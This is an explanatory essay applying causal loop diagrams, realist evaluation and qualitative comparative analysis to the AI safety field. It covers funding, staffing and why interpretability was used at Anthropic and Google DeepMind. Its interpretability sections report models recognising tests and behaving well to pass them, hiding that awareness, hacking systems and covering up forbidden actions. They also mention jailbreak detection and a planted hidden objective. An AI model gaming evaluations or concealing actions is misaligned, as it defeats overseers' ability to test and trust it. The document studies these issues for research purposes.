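The diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. A variable has to be something that can go up or down, such as "funding" but not "the funding landscape". A plus sign on an arrow from A to B means that when A rises, B ends up higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that B ends up lower. Even with a plus sign, B can rise while A falls. For example, if fewer people become mentors this year than last year, the total number of mentors may still rise, but more slowly.

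Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is reinforcing, so a change comes back and strengthens itself. A loop with an odd number is balancing and weakens the change.

Vandenbroeck, Goossens and Clemens, in *Tackling Obesities* (2007), a report for the British government, give an example of each. When shoppers want convenience, manufacturers offer more ready-made food, people lose their cooking skills, and they then want convenience even more:

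demand for convenience →(+) convenient food →(+) loss of cooking skills →(+) demand for convenience

Hunger is a balancing loop, because a fall in the body's energy makes people look for food, which restores the energy:

available energy →(−) need for energy →(+) effort to get food →(+) available energy

The Cascade Institute's *Causal Loop Diagrams Handbook Summary* (2024) says that using these diagrams requires no specialised knowledge, but that some features may seem counter-intuitive. "Reinforcing" is probably the most misleading term, since a reinforcing loop can also drive a decline. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) gives the example of credit-score lending, where a virtuous circle can turn vicious for some groups and make it even harder for them to build credit.

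Many loops also contain delays, which modellers mark with a double bar across the arrow. The delay between training someone and that person training others can matter as much as the loop itself, as the mentor example below shows.

### Where the diagrams come from

Causal loop diagrams grew out of system dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) describes system dynamics as using informal maps and computer simulations to understand complex problems in terms of feedback. A simulation needs stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or drains away, such as the number of mentors, and a flow is the rate at which it changes, such as promotions per year.

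Barbrook-Johnson and Penn write in *Systems Mapping* (2022) that Forrester's early work contains flow diagrams but no causal loop diagrams. Modellers seem to have introduced the latter afterwards, to explain simulations they had already designed. John Sterman, also at MIT, set out rules for drawing them in his textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000). Many people now draw the diagrams without building a simulation.

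According to Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, a group building a causal loop diagram usually collects evidence, lists the variables, and chooses a "core system engine", the few variables and loops that seem to drive the rest. The group draws the engine with about twenty variables around it, shows the draft to as many critics as possible, and adds more variables only once the core has settled. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn consider the criticism arguably the most important stage and the most underestimated. They also warn against "container concepts" such as "Technology", which can mean many things. "Talent" would be a container concept in AI safety, because employers are short of experienced research leaders but turn away large numbers of recent graduates.

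*Group model building* (2014) reviews this kind of group work and is generally positive. It suggests that taking part improves people's understanding of a problem and helps them agree on what to do. Both benefits are useful in a field whose members disagree about strategy, but a group can also agree to draw a causal link that doesn't exist.

### A diagram of the AI safety field

SyDFAIS, a 2025 framework for planning the growth of AI safety, suggests two loops. In one, organisations with strong research attract more funding, do more research and gain influence. In the other, media campaigns raise public concern, which leads to hasty policies that hinder useful safety work. SyDFAIS was written in about 20 hours for a course, and it offers the loops as untested examples of what one might observe. The second is a one-way chain, because nothing leads from safety work back to the media. It would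 become a loop if more safety work brought more media coverage, for instance because researchers publicise their results.

The table completes these two loops and adds four others.

| Loop | Arrows | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | research output →(+) credibility →(+) funding →(+) researchers →(+) research output | 0 | Reinforcing |
| Training | mentors →(+) fellows →(+, after some years) mentors | 0 | Reinforcing |
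| Mentors' time | junior researchers →(−) supervision available for each →(+) junior hiring →(+) junior researchers | 1 | Balancing |
| Funders' time | researchers →(+) grant proposals →(−) time to examine each →(+) funding →(+) researchers | 1 | Balancing |
| Company pay | independent research →(+) companies' demand for safety researchers →(+) pay gap →(−) independent researchers →(+) independent research | 1 | Balancing |
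| Backlash | safety work →(+) media coverage →(+) public concern →(+) hasty policy →(−) safety work | 1 | Balancing |

A logic model would contain only the first three arrows of the reputation loop. It could not represent the four balancing loops, which help explain why doubling the funding may not bring in twice as many researchers.

Some of the signs depend on where the evaluator draws the map's boundary. A researcher who leaves a non-profit for Anthropic's safety team is a loss to independent research but not to safety research as a whole, so the pay loop might disappear from a map of all safety research. The backlash loop is even less certain, because public concern about AI may lead to bad policy but also seems to have helped produce the company commitments and transparency laws in the outcome harvest. Drawing both effects gives one balancing and one reinforcing loop, and the diagram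 can't show which is stronger.

### How fast the field is growing

A public count of AI safety organisations in September 2025 found about 620 full-time equivalent staff in technical work and 489 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, or about 1,100 in all. The same author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Several growth rates follow from these figures:

- The whole field grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, if both totals are right.
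- Technical staff grew by about 27% a year over the same period.
- A curve fitted to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.
- The 2025 list itself implies growth in technical staff of only about 15% a year since 2022.

The last figure is so low because the list has only one headcount per organisation, which the author used for every year the organisation existed. Adding up the technical organisations that existed in 2022 therefore gives about 400 people, compared with 300 in the older estimate. Many of these organisations have grown since 2022, so the true growth rate for technical staff is probably well above 15%.

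The totals are rough as well. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. One researcher wrote that the entry for his centre was a major undercount, showing 10 technical staff where he would have put 18. Another, at a centre listed with 25 non-technical staff, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. Anyone who quotes "1,100 people" or "21% growth" should say which organisations and years the figure covers.

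### Where the money comes from

Funding has grown much faster than any of these rates. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

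Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders. The table adds up its entries.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
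| Seven others | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds up the public grants of two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The totals also count some money twice because these funders make grants to one another.

The fall in Coefficient Giving's share probably overstates how far funding has spread. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main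 2026 round. A diagram with a single "funding" variable hides this concentration. If Moskovitz and Tuna cut their funding, the reputation loop could run in reverse, with fewer researchers producing less work and attracting fewer new donors.

### Does credibility bring in funding?

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, seems to be a good example of the reputation loop. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026, after AI agents hacked the developer hub Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. By September, Coefficient Giving had announced that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

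The order of events is consistent with the loop, but also with other explanations. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started, so it didn't need an outside investigation to learn how good the group was. It was also increasing its spending generally. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes a second case, a research non-profit that won commitments from several funders in 2025 and used some of the money to expand its technical team. Support from several funders is better evidence of a reputation than renewed support from one, but the account comes from the group itself, and funding for the field was rising that year anyway.

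Coefficient Giving attributes the overall increase mostly to events outside the loop. Its leaders now think transformative AI may arrive sooner, partly because models are improving rapidly, and they expect a wave of new donors. They mention track records when they explain particular grants. So credibility may largely determine who gets the money, while AI progress and donors' wealth may determine how much there is.

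The wealth of AI companies has opposing effects on the number of independent researchers. Smith cites an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, some of which would presumably go to AI safety. But the same wealth lets companies pay salaries that non-profits struggle to match. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete, which means each million dollars pays for fewer people.

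### Which people are scarce

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their answers help explain the balancing loop for mentors' time, in which a shortage of experienced mentors limits hiring. Since each senior person could supervise only a few juniors, technical organisations hired people who needed little supervision, even when they had money for more staff. At some larger organisations, however, managers had room for new staff but no permission to hire them.

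MATS Research distinguishes three types of researcher. Most technical teams currently want "Iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. A majority of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine work. Demand was also growing for "Amplifiers", who manage projects and turn research into action. For policy jobs, the main gap was direct experience of government. These findings come from interviews that record impressions and included few people from governance, so they support the general pattern better than the forecasts. MATS trains mostly junior researchers, so it has little to gain from reporting that the field struggles to absorb them.

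These interviews suggest another loop, with a long delay. Employers told MATS Research that experienced engineers use AI tools better than beginners do, and that they expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. If organisations therefore stop hiring juniors, they may have even fewer senior people to choose from some years later.

Funders are short of staff too. Coefficient Giving calls staff time "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact", and one estimate from early 2026 counted only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Coefficient Giving has responded by shortening its investigations, and it approved an initial $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Shorter investigations weaken the balancing loop for funders' time, though quicker decisions may be worse. An April 2026 review of hiring needs also listed senior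 operations managers and people with both policy and technical knowledge as scarce, partly on anecdotal evidence.

### Mentors who train mentors

A small calculation shows what a loop and a delay do to the field's growth. Suppose a field has 100 mentors. Each trains three fellows a year, a tenth of fellows become mentors, and 5% of mentors leave each year. If M is the number of mentors and promotion takes no extra time, then each year:

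M next year = 0.95M + (3 × 0.1)M = 1.25M

The number of mentors grows by 25% a year. Now suppose that promotion takes three years longer. This year's new mentors then come from the fellows of earlier years, when there were fewer mentors to train them:

M(t + 1) = 0.95M(t) + 0.3M(t − 3)

Once growth is steady, M rises by the same factor g every year, and g has to satisfy

g = 0.95 + 0.3/g³

The solution is about 1.148, since 1.148³ is 1.513 and 0.95 + 0.3/1.513 is 1.148. The delay cuts growth from 25% to just under 15% a year. If promotions and departures happen continuously instead of once a year, the rates are 25% without the delay and about 14.5% with it.

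In a one-way chain, the original 100 mentors are a fixed input. They train 300 fellows a year, 30 of whom become mentors, while five mentors leave, so the total rises by 25 every year. The next table compares this chain with the loop, assuming the programme is new and has no earlier fellows waiting to become mentors.

| Year | Chain, no delay | Chain, three-year delay | Loop, no delay | Loop, three-year delay |
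|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 175 | 85 | 195 | 86 |
| 5 | 225 | 135 | 305 | 134 |
| 10 | 350 | 260 | 931 | 263 |
| 20 | 600 | 510 | 8,674 | 1,045 |

With the delay, the number of mentors falls for the first three years, because some leave before any fellow is ready to replace them. A funder who judged the programme in year three would conclude that it had failed. The delayed loop gives almost the same result as the delayed chain for the first ten years, and a much larger one only later. A logic model with realistic delays would therefore be adequate for a five-year grant, and the loop matters mainly to funders with longer horizons. Funders who expect transformative AI within a few years have less reason to rely on the loop and more reason to recruit experienced people from other fields.

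The diagram in this example would have the same arrows and signs whether the field grew or shrank, because it leaves out the numbers that determine the outcome. If one fellow in twenty became a mentor, growth with the delay would be about 7% a year. If only one in a hundred did, the 100 mentors would train three replacements a year and lose five, and the field would shrink.

### Too many arrows, too few numbers

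The best-known causal loop diagram is the map of obesity that Vandenbroeck and colleagues built for Foresight, the British government's programme for long-term thinking. In a series of workshops with experts, they expanded three core loops about the body's energy balance into a map with about 100 factors and more than 300 connections, according to *Group model building*. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn consider the map influential, but note that people also cite it as a "horrendogram", a diagram so complicated that it makes the problem look hopeless.

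The map grew so large partly because almost any arrow between two aspects of eating or exercise sounds plausible. AI safety has the same problem, since one could easily add arrows from conferences to collaboration, from collaboration to research quality, and from house prices in San Francisco to many other variables. A large map can also mislead readers about where to act. Vandenbroeck and colleagues look for leverage points at hubs where many arrows meet, but the number of arrows around a variable depends partly on how finely the people drawing the map divided that part of the subject. Machine-learning researchers mapping AI safety, for example, might well give technical research twenty arrows and government three.

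The obesity map had some influence. Foresight (2017) says that England's first obesity strategy followed soon after the map and openly drew on its approach, but that it would be "foolish" to credit the report with the modest improvements since. The map may have persuaded officials that obesity had many causes without showing them which to tackle first.

Vandenbroeck and colleagues said their map was "not a predictive model", and they left out delays. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. It argues that this loop "supplies no growth law by itself", because neither step is automatic and shortages of computing power or data may limit both. Likewise, a loop between funding and credibility in AI safety does not by itself predict how the field will grow, because neither automatically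 increases the other.

Turning the diagram into a simulation would require a number for every arrow. For the training loop alone, an evaluator would need to know how many fellows each mentor can take, how many of them later become mentors, how long that takes, and how many mentors leave. Published placement rates supply none of these numbers, and credibility has no agreed unit. Even with good data, the arrows might be wrong. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) says that system dynamics as a field has not done enough to examine its causal assumptions, and cites Sterman's advice to use statistical methods for this.

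An evaluator could start with the arrow from credibility to funding. Funders have records of the groups they accepted and rejected, so the evaluator could check whether a group's funding rose after an outside body used its work, and compare the change with that of similar groups over the same months. This would separate the effect of reputation from the general rise in funding, which the stories of Redwood and FAR.AI can't do. For the training loop, programmes could ask former fellows each year whether they now supervise anyone. That would cost little, and after a few cohorts it would give both the promotion rate and the delay before promotion.

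## Realist evaluation: why interpretability research was used in some places and not others

Realist evaluation is a method for finding out why the same activity succeeds in one place and fails in another. Evaluators who use it ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why. In a causal loop diagram, by contrast, each arrow has a single sign, which implies that a cause works the same way everywhere.

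Two British social scientists, Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, set out the method in *Realistic Evaluation* (1997). They argued that a programme offers people resources, such as money, advice or equipment, and that any change comes from what people decide to do with them, which depends on their circumstances. Rogers's example of car-park cameras comes from their work. If cameras work by helping the police catch thieves, arrests should go up. If they work by drawing in more drivers, the car park should get busier, which can't happen in a commuter car park that is already full by nine in the morning.

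### Stating and testing an explanation

A context-mechanism-outcome statement puts such an explanation into a form that an evaluator can test. The context is the set of conditions that decide whether a mechanism operates, and the mechanism is the reasoning or response of people that turns an opportunity into a result:

context + mechanism → outcome

One statement about the cameras might be that in a half-empty car park (context), drivers feel safer and start parking there (mechanism), so more people are about and theft falls (outcome).

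The evaluator usually drafts several statements from earlier research and the programme staff's assumptions, then collects evidence on all three parts (context, mechanism and outcome) in places where the context differs. Pawson advised interviewers to explain the theory to interviewees and invite them to correct it. If a statement holds only in some places, the evaluator narrows the context. If people responded for a different reason, the evaluator replaces the mechanism. The evaluator drops any statement that the evidence doesn't support.

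### Research use in six governments

The Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence programme (BCURE) aimed to get people in power to use research, which alignment researchers also want. The UK Department for International Development (DFID) spent £15.7 million on it between 2013 and 2017. Its six projects in 12 African and Asian countries trained and mentored officials, helped ministries develop tools for handling evidence, and organised policy discussions.

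Vogel and Punton's (2018) *Final Evaluation of the Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) Programme* reports on a three-year realist evaluation that focused on six of the countries. The team at Itad consulted 567 people over three rounds of research and wrote 15 country reports. They spoke to trainees' managers and to colleagues who had not taken part, which let them check what the trainees said about themselves. They identified seven mechanisms behind the programme's successes. The last column of the table shows what each might look like in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

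| Mechanism | In government | In interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | A trusted outside partner gives flexible support throughout a reform | Researchers work alongside the staff who test a model before release |
| Self-efficacy | Practice or coaching gives officials confidence | Testers learn to use a tool without its inventors |
| Facilitation | A tool makes officials' work easier | A cheap detector saves reviewers time |
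| Reinforcement | Rewards, reminders or rules motivate officials | Company policy requires a look inside the model |
| Showcasing | A good example persuades others | One company's audit impresses another's researchers |
| Adoption | Senior officials make a practice standard | Managers make a tool part of every audit |
| Critical mass | So many officials change that colleagues follow | So many teams use a tool that others expect to |

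The last mechanism shows how a statement can fail. BCURE's projects commonly assumed that if they trained enough officials (context), colleagues would notice and copy them (mechanism), and the use of evidence would spread (outcome). Vogel and Punton found little sign of this, even where trainees had changed how they worked. They suggest that some trainees had no chance to apply what they had learned, some were scattered across departments, and others worked in units with little power. A revised statement would therefore narrow the context to cases where several people from the same unit train together, their managers take part, and their daily work calls for the new skills.

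All six projects used training, with very different results. Where officials routinely changed how they handled evidence, the projects had often given them greater confidence along with useful tools and some incentive to use them. The most promising cases were the governments of Bangladesh and Sierra Leone and the parliament of Kenya, where leaders introduced new procedures and technical staff received training. National training institutes in Bangladesh and Pakistan adopted courses on using evidence, which would count as a success in a logic model. But Vogel and Punton warn that institutes adopting courses on this scale tend to shorten them and drop the follow-up support that had made them work.

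A finding that success depends on context is easily lost when a funder wants to know whether its money was well spent. Vogel and Punton called even their strongest findings tentative, because four years is a short time to change a government. DFID, the funder, was less cautious. Its *Management Response Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence* says the evaluation demonstrated good results "across the twelve partner countries", although the evaluators had concentrated on half of them.

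### A tool that failed its test

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with nearly every f equal to 0

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a question or a threat.

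Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the activations. They expected a classifier built on a few readable features to do better than the probe on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

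They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat a threatening text in capitals. The scores below are the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

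| Classifier | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature from the autoencoder | Could not fit even the training examples | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's rewritten activations | About 0.002 below the first row | About 0.05 below the first row |

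The last row suggests that the autoencoder loses information that matters most when requests are unfamiliar. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have made them change direction. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on similar tasks. Other groups had poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer them, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

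The tool did help the team find a flaw in the training data, though they had not set out to test it for this. While looking through the features, they noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by spotting question marks. They corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well.

### What Anthropic used

Anthropic looks at first like the opposite case. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in its usual tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team identified a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly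 8%. That figure is imprecise because altering activations can have side effects, and Google DeepMind describes ruling these out as a core difficulty of such work.

But Lindsey's team got this result with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. So when the two companies knew what they wanted to detect or change, they had much the same experience with sparse autoencoders, and a simpler method was enough for both. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to look for reasons why sparse autoencoders succeeded at Anthropic and failed at Google DeepMind.

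Anthropic did report success with sparse autoencoders in a different kind of task. In 2025 it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the autoencoder was one of the tools that helped. Later audits used newer methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model puts activations into words and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the words. Anthropic used this system while examining Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Kantamneni, who had helped show the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders at MIT, had by then joined Anthropic.

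The question for a realist evaluation is therefore why Anthropic's researchers used interpretability in decisions about real models while Google DeepMind's were moving away from their main interpretability tool.

### Three possible explanations

| | Context | Mechanism | Outcome | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Investigators can't collect clean examples of what worries them | They look inside the model because they have no other way to isolate it | They use interpretability; with good examples they choose a simple classifier | Audits without interpretability find just as much |
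| A release to judge | Researchers work closely with staff who must soon assess a model | Those staff need an answer and believe the researchers can supply it | The findings enter the company's audit | Staff elsewhere have the same contact and need, and ignore the research |
| Senior backing | The chief executive calls interpretability essential | Researchers expect the company to reward persistence | The company keeps favouring ambitious methods after weak results | The team switches to simpler methods when they work better |

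An earlier, simpler version of the first explanation was that interpretability helps when investigators don't know what they are looking for. The Sonnet 4.5 case counts against that version, because Lindsey's team knew it wanted to suppress the model's awareness of tests. The team lacked test material realistic enough that the model wouldn't recognize it as a test, and Google DeepMind says such material is very hard to construct.

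Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the hidden-objective exercise, drew a similar distinction in an online discussion of DeepMind's results. He thought perhaps 35% of the value of interpretability came from discovering unexpected problems, and more from overseeing kinds of thinking that nobody has the data to isolate. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person believes, and both look the same whenever the person is right. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The first explanation depends on which of them is right.

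The evidence so far is mixed. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well in the hidden-objective exercise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their tool helped automated investigators find a planted fault even without the training data. But a company auditing its own model normally has that data, so for Anthropic the simpler search remains a serious alternative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested reading a model's individual neurons without an autoencoder. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Finding the same pattern with a different tool favours the first explanation.

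The second explanation fits what is public about Sonnet 4.5, where an ordinary test had broken shortly before a release. Smith and colleagues had chosen their own task to find out whether a tool worked. BCURE offers some support by analogy, since its projects did best when they found an existing need and a partner who trusted them. But comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Smith and colleagues' work means comparing an audit with a research project, and Google DeepMind has audits too. An evaluator could test the explanation properly by asking the staff who assess models at both companies when they last consulted the interpretability team and what they would have done without it.

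Of the three explanations, senior backing is the weakest at explaining which tools people used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that many risks of AI follow from its opacity and would be much easier to address if people could see inside the models. Such support may well explain why Anthropic has a large team, but not why that team used a vector from two prompts when the field had spent years on a more sophisticated method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool", which could reflect loyalty to an established programme or the tool's usefulness for exploration.

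All three explanations concern how people respond, but the technology itself may explain more. Smith and colleagues suggest that their autoencoders may have missed important concepts or represented them badly. Marks replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten a linear probe on this task, so the test was weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are mostly legible, which would make autoencoders unnecessary. If better autoencoders started to beat linear probes on DeepMind's task, their quality would be a better explanation than context.

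### How the two companies converged

By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole models. Its researchers now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on current models that can show whether they are making progress, and try the simplest methods first. They still regard sparse autoencoders as powerful for discovering things nobody has thought to look for, but recommend building a dataset instead when the thing to study is clear.

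Anthropic's audit may have influenced Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team uses Sonnet 4.5 as its opening example, and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, began a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with the same case. That looks like showcasing, one of the seven mechanisms in the BCURE evaluation. But the team had turned away from sparse autoencoders in March 2025, six months before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so the audit could have reinforced the change but not started it.

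A year later Anthropic announced a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says his team has moved from a long-term attempt to understand models fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to explain why Claude and other AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

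Because the two companies converged, a lasting difference in company culture is a less convincing explanation. The convergence also gives an evaluator a better comparison, between each company's earlier and later practice. Both teams first hoped to explain a model completely, and both changed course as models became harder to test from outside. That fits the explanation about missing examples, but disappointment with the older research would have pushed them the same way, and Google DeepMind gives it as one of its reasons.

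### Context or mechanism?

People who use the method often struggle to tell a context from a mechanism. In the BCURE evaluation, Vogel and Punton include a high level of trust in their definition of accompaniment, which is a mechanism, but they also say that accompaniment was possible where earlier activities had built trust, which makes trust part of the context. Adoption, another of their mechanisms, looks more like an outcome. The second explanation above also blurs context and mechanism, since the auditors' belief in the researchers could be something they already had or a response to what the researchers offered.

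Vogel and Punton's report also uses a four-part version that lists the intervention separately, so that evaluators don't confuse what a programme supplied with how people reacted. *What's in a Mechanism?* (Dalkin et al., 2015) similarly proposes splitting each mechanism into the resource and the reasoning it prompts. For interpretability, the resource would be a readable account of the model's activations, and the reasoning would be an auditor's judgement that the account reveals something the ordinary tests missed. This split is clearer, but the evaluator still has to decide when a belief began, and dated records help with that. An email from before the research started is evidence about context, and a decision made after reading a result is better evidence of a mechanism.

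After their first year on BCURE, Punton, Vogel and Lloyd noted in *Reflections from a Realist Evaluation in Progress* (2016) that there were few guidelines on what counted as a good realist evaluation. They had some by the end, and Itad's *Annexes for BCURE Evaluation* (2018) include a section on a set of standards called RAMESES. Such standards can make evaluators describe their reasoning, but evaluators may still find an explanation too easily.

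The two companies differ in dozens of ways, so an evaluator could have found a plausible explanation for almost any result. If Google DeepMind had used interpretability in its audits and Anthropic had abandoned it, the evaluator could have said that Google's huge products created a need for monitoring, while a smaller company couldn't spare the researchers. The three statements in the table have the same weakness because they were written after the events they explain. Confirming one of them also wouldn't show how much interpretability had improved anyone's decisions.

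A fairer test would use a company that wasn't involved in forming the statements, and would record the predictions beforehand. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the first explanation is right, OpenAI's investigators should examine the model's internals more often, mainly for questions where they can't collect good examples. If they don't, and later incidents show that they missed nothing important, the explanation is wrong or its context needs narrowing again. If the second explanation is right, researchers who work closely with the people judging a release should use the tools most. An evaluator would need to interview both those who used the tools and those who turned them down, and some of them may not be free to explain their choice.

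## Qualitative comparative analysis: a dozen alignment research programmes

Comparing only two companies leaves too many possible explanations, and qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) narrows them down by adding cases. The evaluator scores each case on the same short list of conditions, then looks for combinations of conditions that reliably go with success. Charles Ragin, an American sociologist, introduced the method in 1987. Evaluators mostly use it for about 15 to 50 cases, which are too many to compare by reading and too few for most statistical methods.

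Regression, the usual statistical tool, typically estimates how much each factor adds by itself. QCA instead looks for causal packages of the kind Mackie described, and allows different packages to lead to the same result.

### Rows, rules and two measures of fit

In the simplest version, each condition is either present (1) or absent (0), and so is the outcome. The evaluator draws up a truth table with one row for every possible combination, so three conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. Cases with the same combination share a row, and a row counts as a success if all or nearly all of its cases succeeded.

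Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", then shortens the list of successful rows. Suppose officials use research that is credible and that they asked for, whether or not it is about their own city:

(credible AND requested AND local) OR (credible AND requested AND NOT local) = credible AND requested

The two rows differ only in "local", which makes no difference to the result, so the evaluator removes it and merges the rows. The evaluator repeats this step until no two combinations can merge.

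A combination is sufficient if the outcome always occurs when the combination is present. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. Real data rarely fit either definition perfectly, so Ragin, in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006), proposed two measures of how closely a combination comes to being sufficient:

consistency = successes with the combination / all cases with the combination

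coverage = successes with the combination / all successes

Consistency measures how reliably cases with the combination succeed, and coverage measures how many of the successes the combination accounts for. Ragin thinks sufficiency is hard to claim when consistency is below 0.75. He also finds 17 successes out of 20 more convincing than three out of three, which could easily be luck.

For a necessary condition, the two formulas swap. Consistency is the share of successes that had the condition, and coverage is the share of cases with the condition that succeeded. Low coverage shows that a condition is trivial. Ragin's example is that almost all heroin addicts in the United States used to drink milk, but hardly any milk drinkers become addicts.

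Cases can also have partial, or "fuzzy", scores. A method that a developer uses on one minor product might score 0.3 for use. If case i scores Xᵢ on the combination and Yᵢ on the outcome, the formulas for sufficiency become:

consistency = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ Xᵢ

coverage = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ Yᵢ

Fuzzy scores record more detail, but Rutten (2025, *Making degreeness count in QCA*) points out that the evaluator does not use them when simplifying the truth table, which still sorts every case as in or out.

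### Why people used some climate research

The Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN) commissions research meant to influence climate policy in developing countries. Scholz, Kirbyshire and Simister (2016), in *Shedding light on causal recipes for development research uptake*, applied QCA to 20 finished CDKN projects. Officials, funders or other intended users had taken up the research from ten of them. The team started with 13 conditions and found three combinations that together accounted for all ten successes.

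| Combination | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credible, well communicated, requested by its users, involved them closely, and influenced wider debate | 8 | A plan for heatwaves in Ahmedabad, India |
| Credible, closely tied to CDKN's other activities, and not aimed at a gap in policy knowledge | 1 | Climate measures for coasts in four countries |
| Credible, well communicated, aimed at a gap in policy knowledge, and without influence on wider debate | 1 | Climate funding for farming in Honduras, Kenya and Bangladesh |

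Ahmedabad's city government was a partner in the research. It adopted the heat plan in 2013 and set aside $100,000 for the first measures. CDKN had assumed that researchers' earlier relationships with policymakers were important, but none of the three combinations included them. Scholz and colleagues note that in Ahmedabad such a relationship had helped create the demand for research, so such relationships may work through other conditions.

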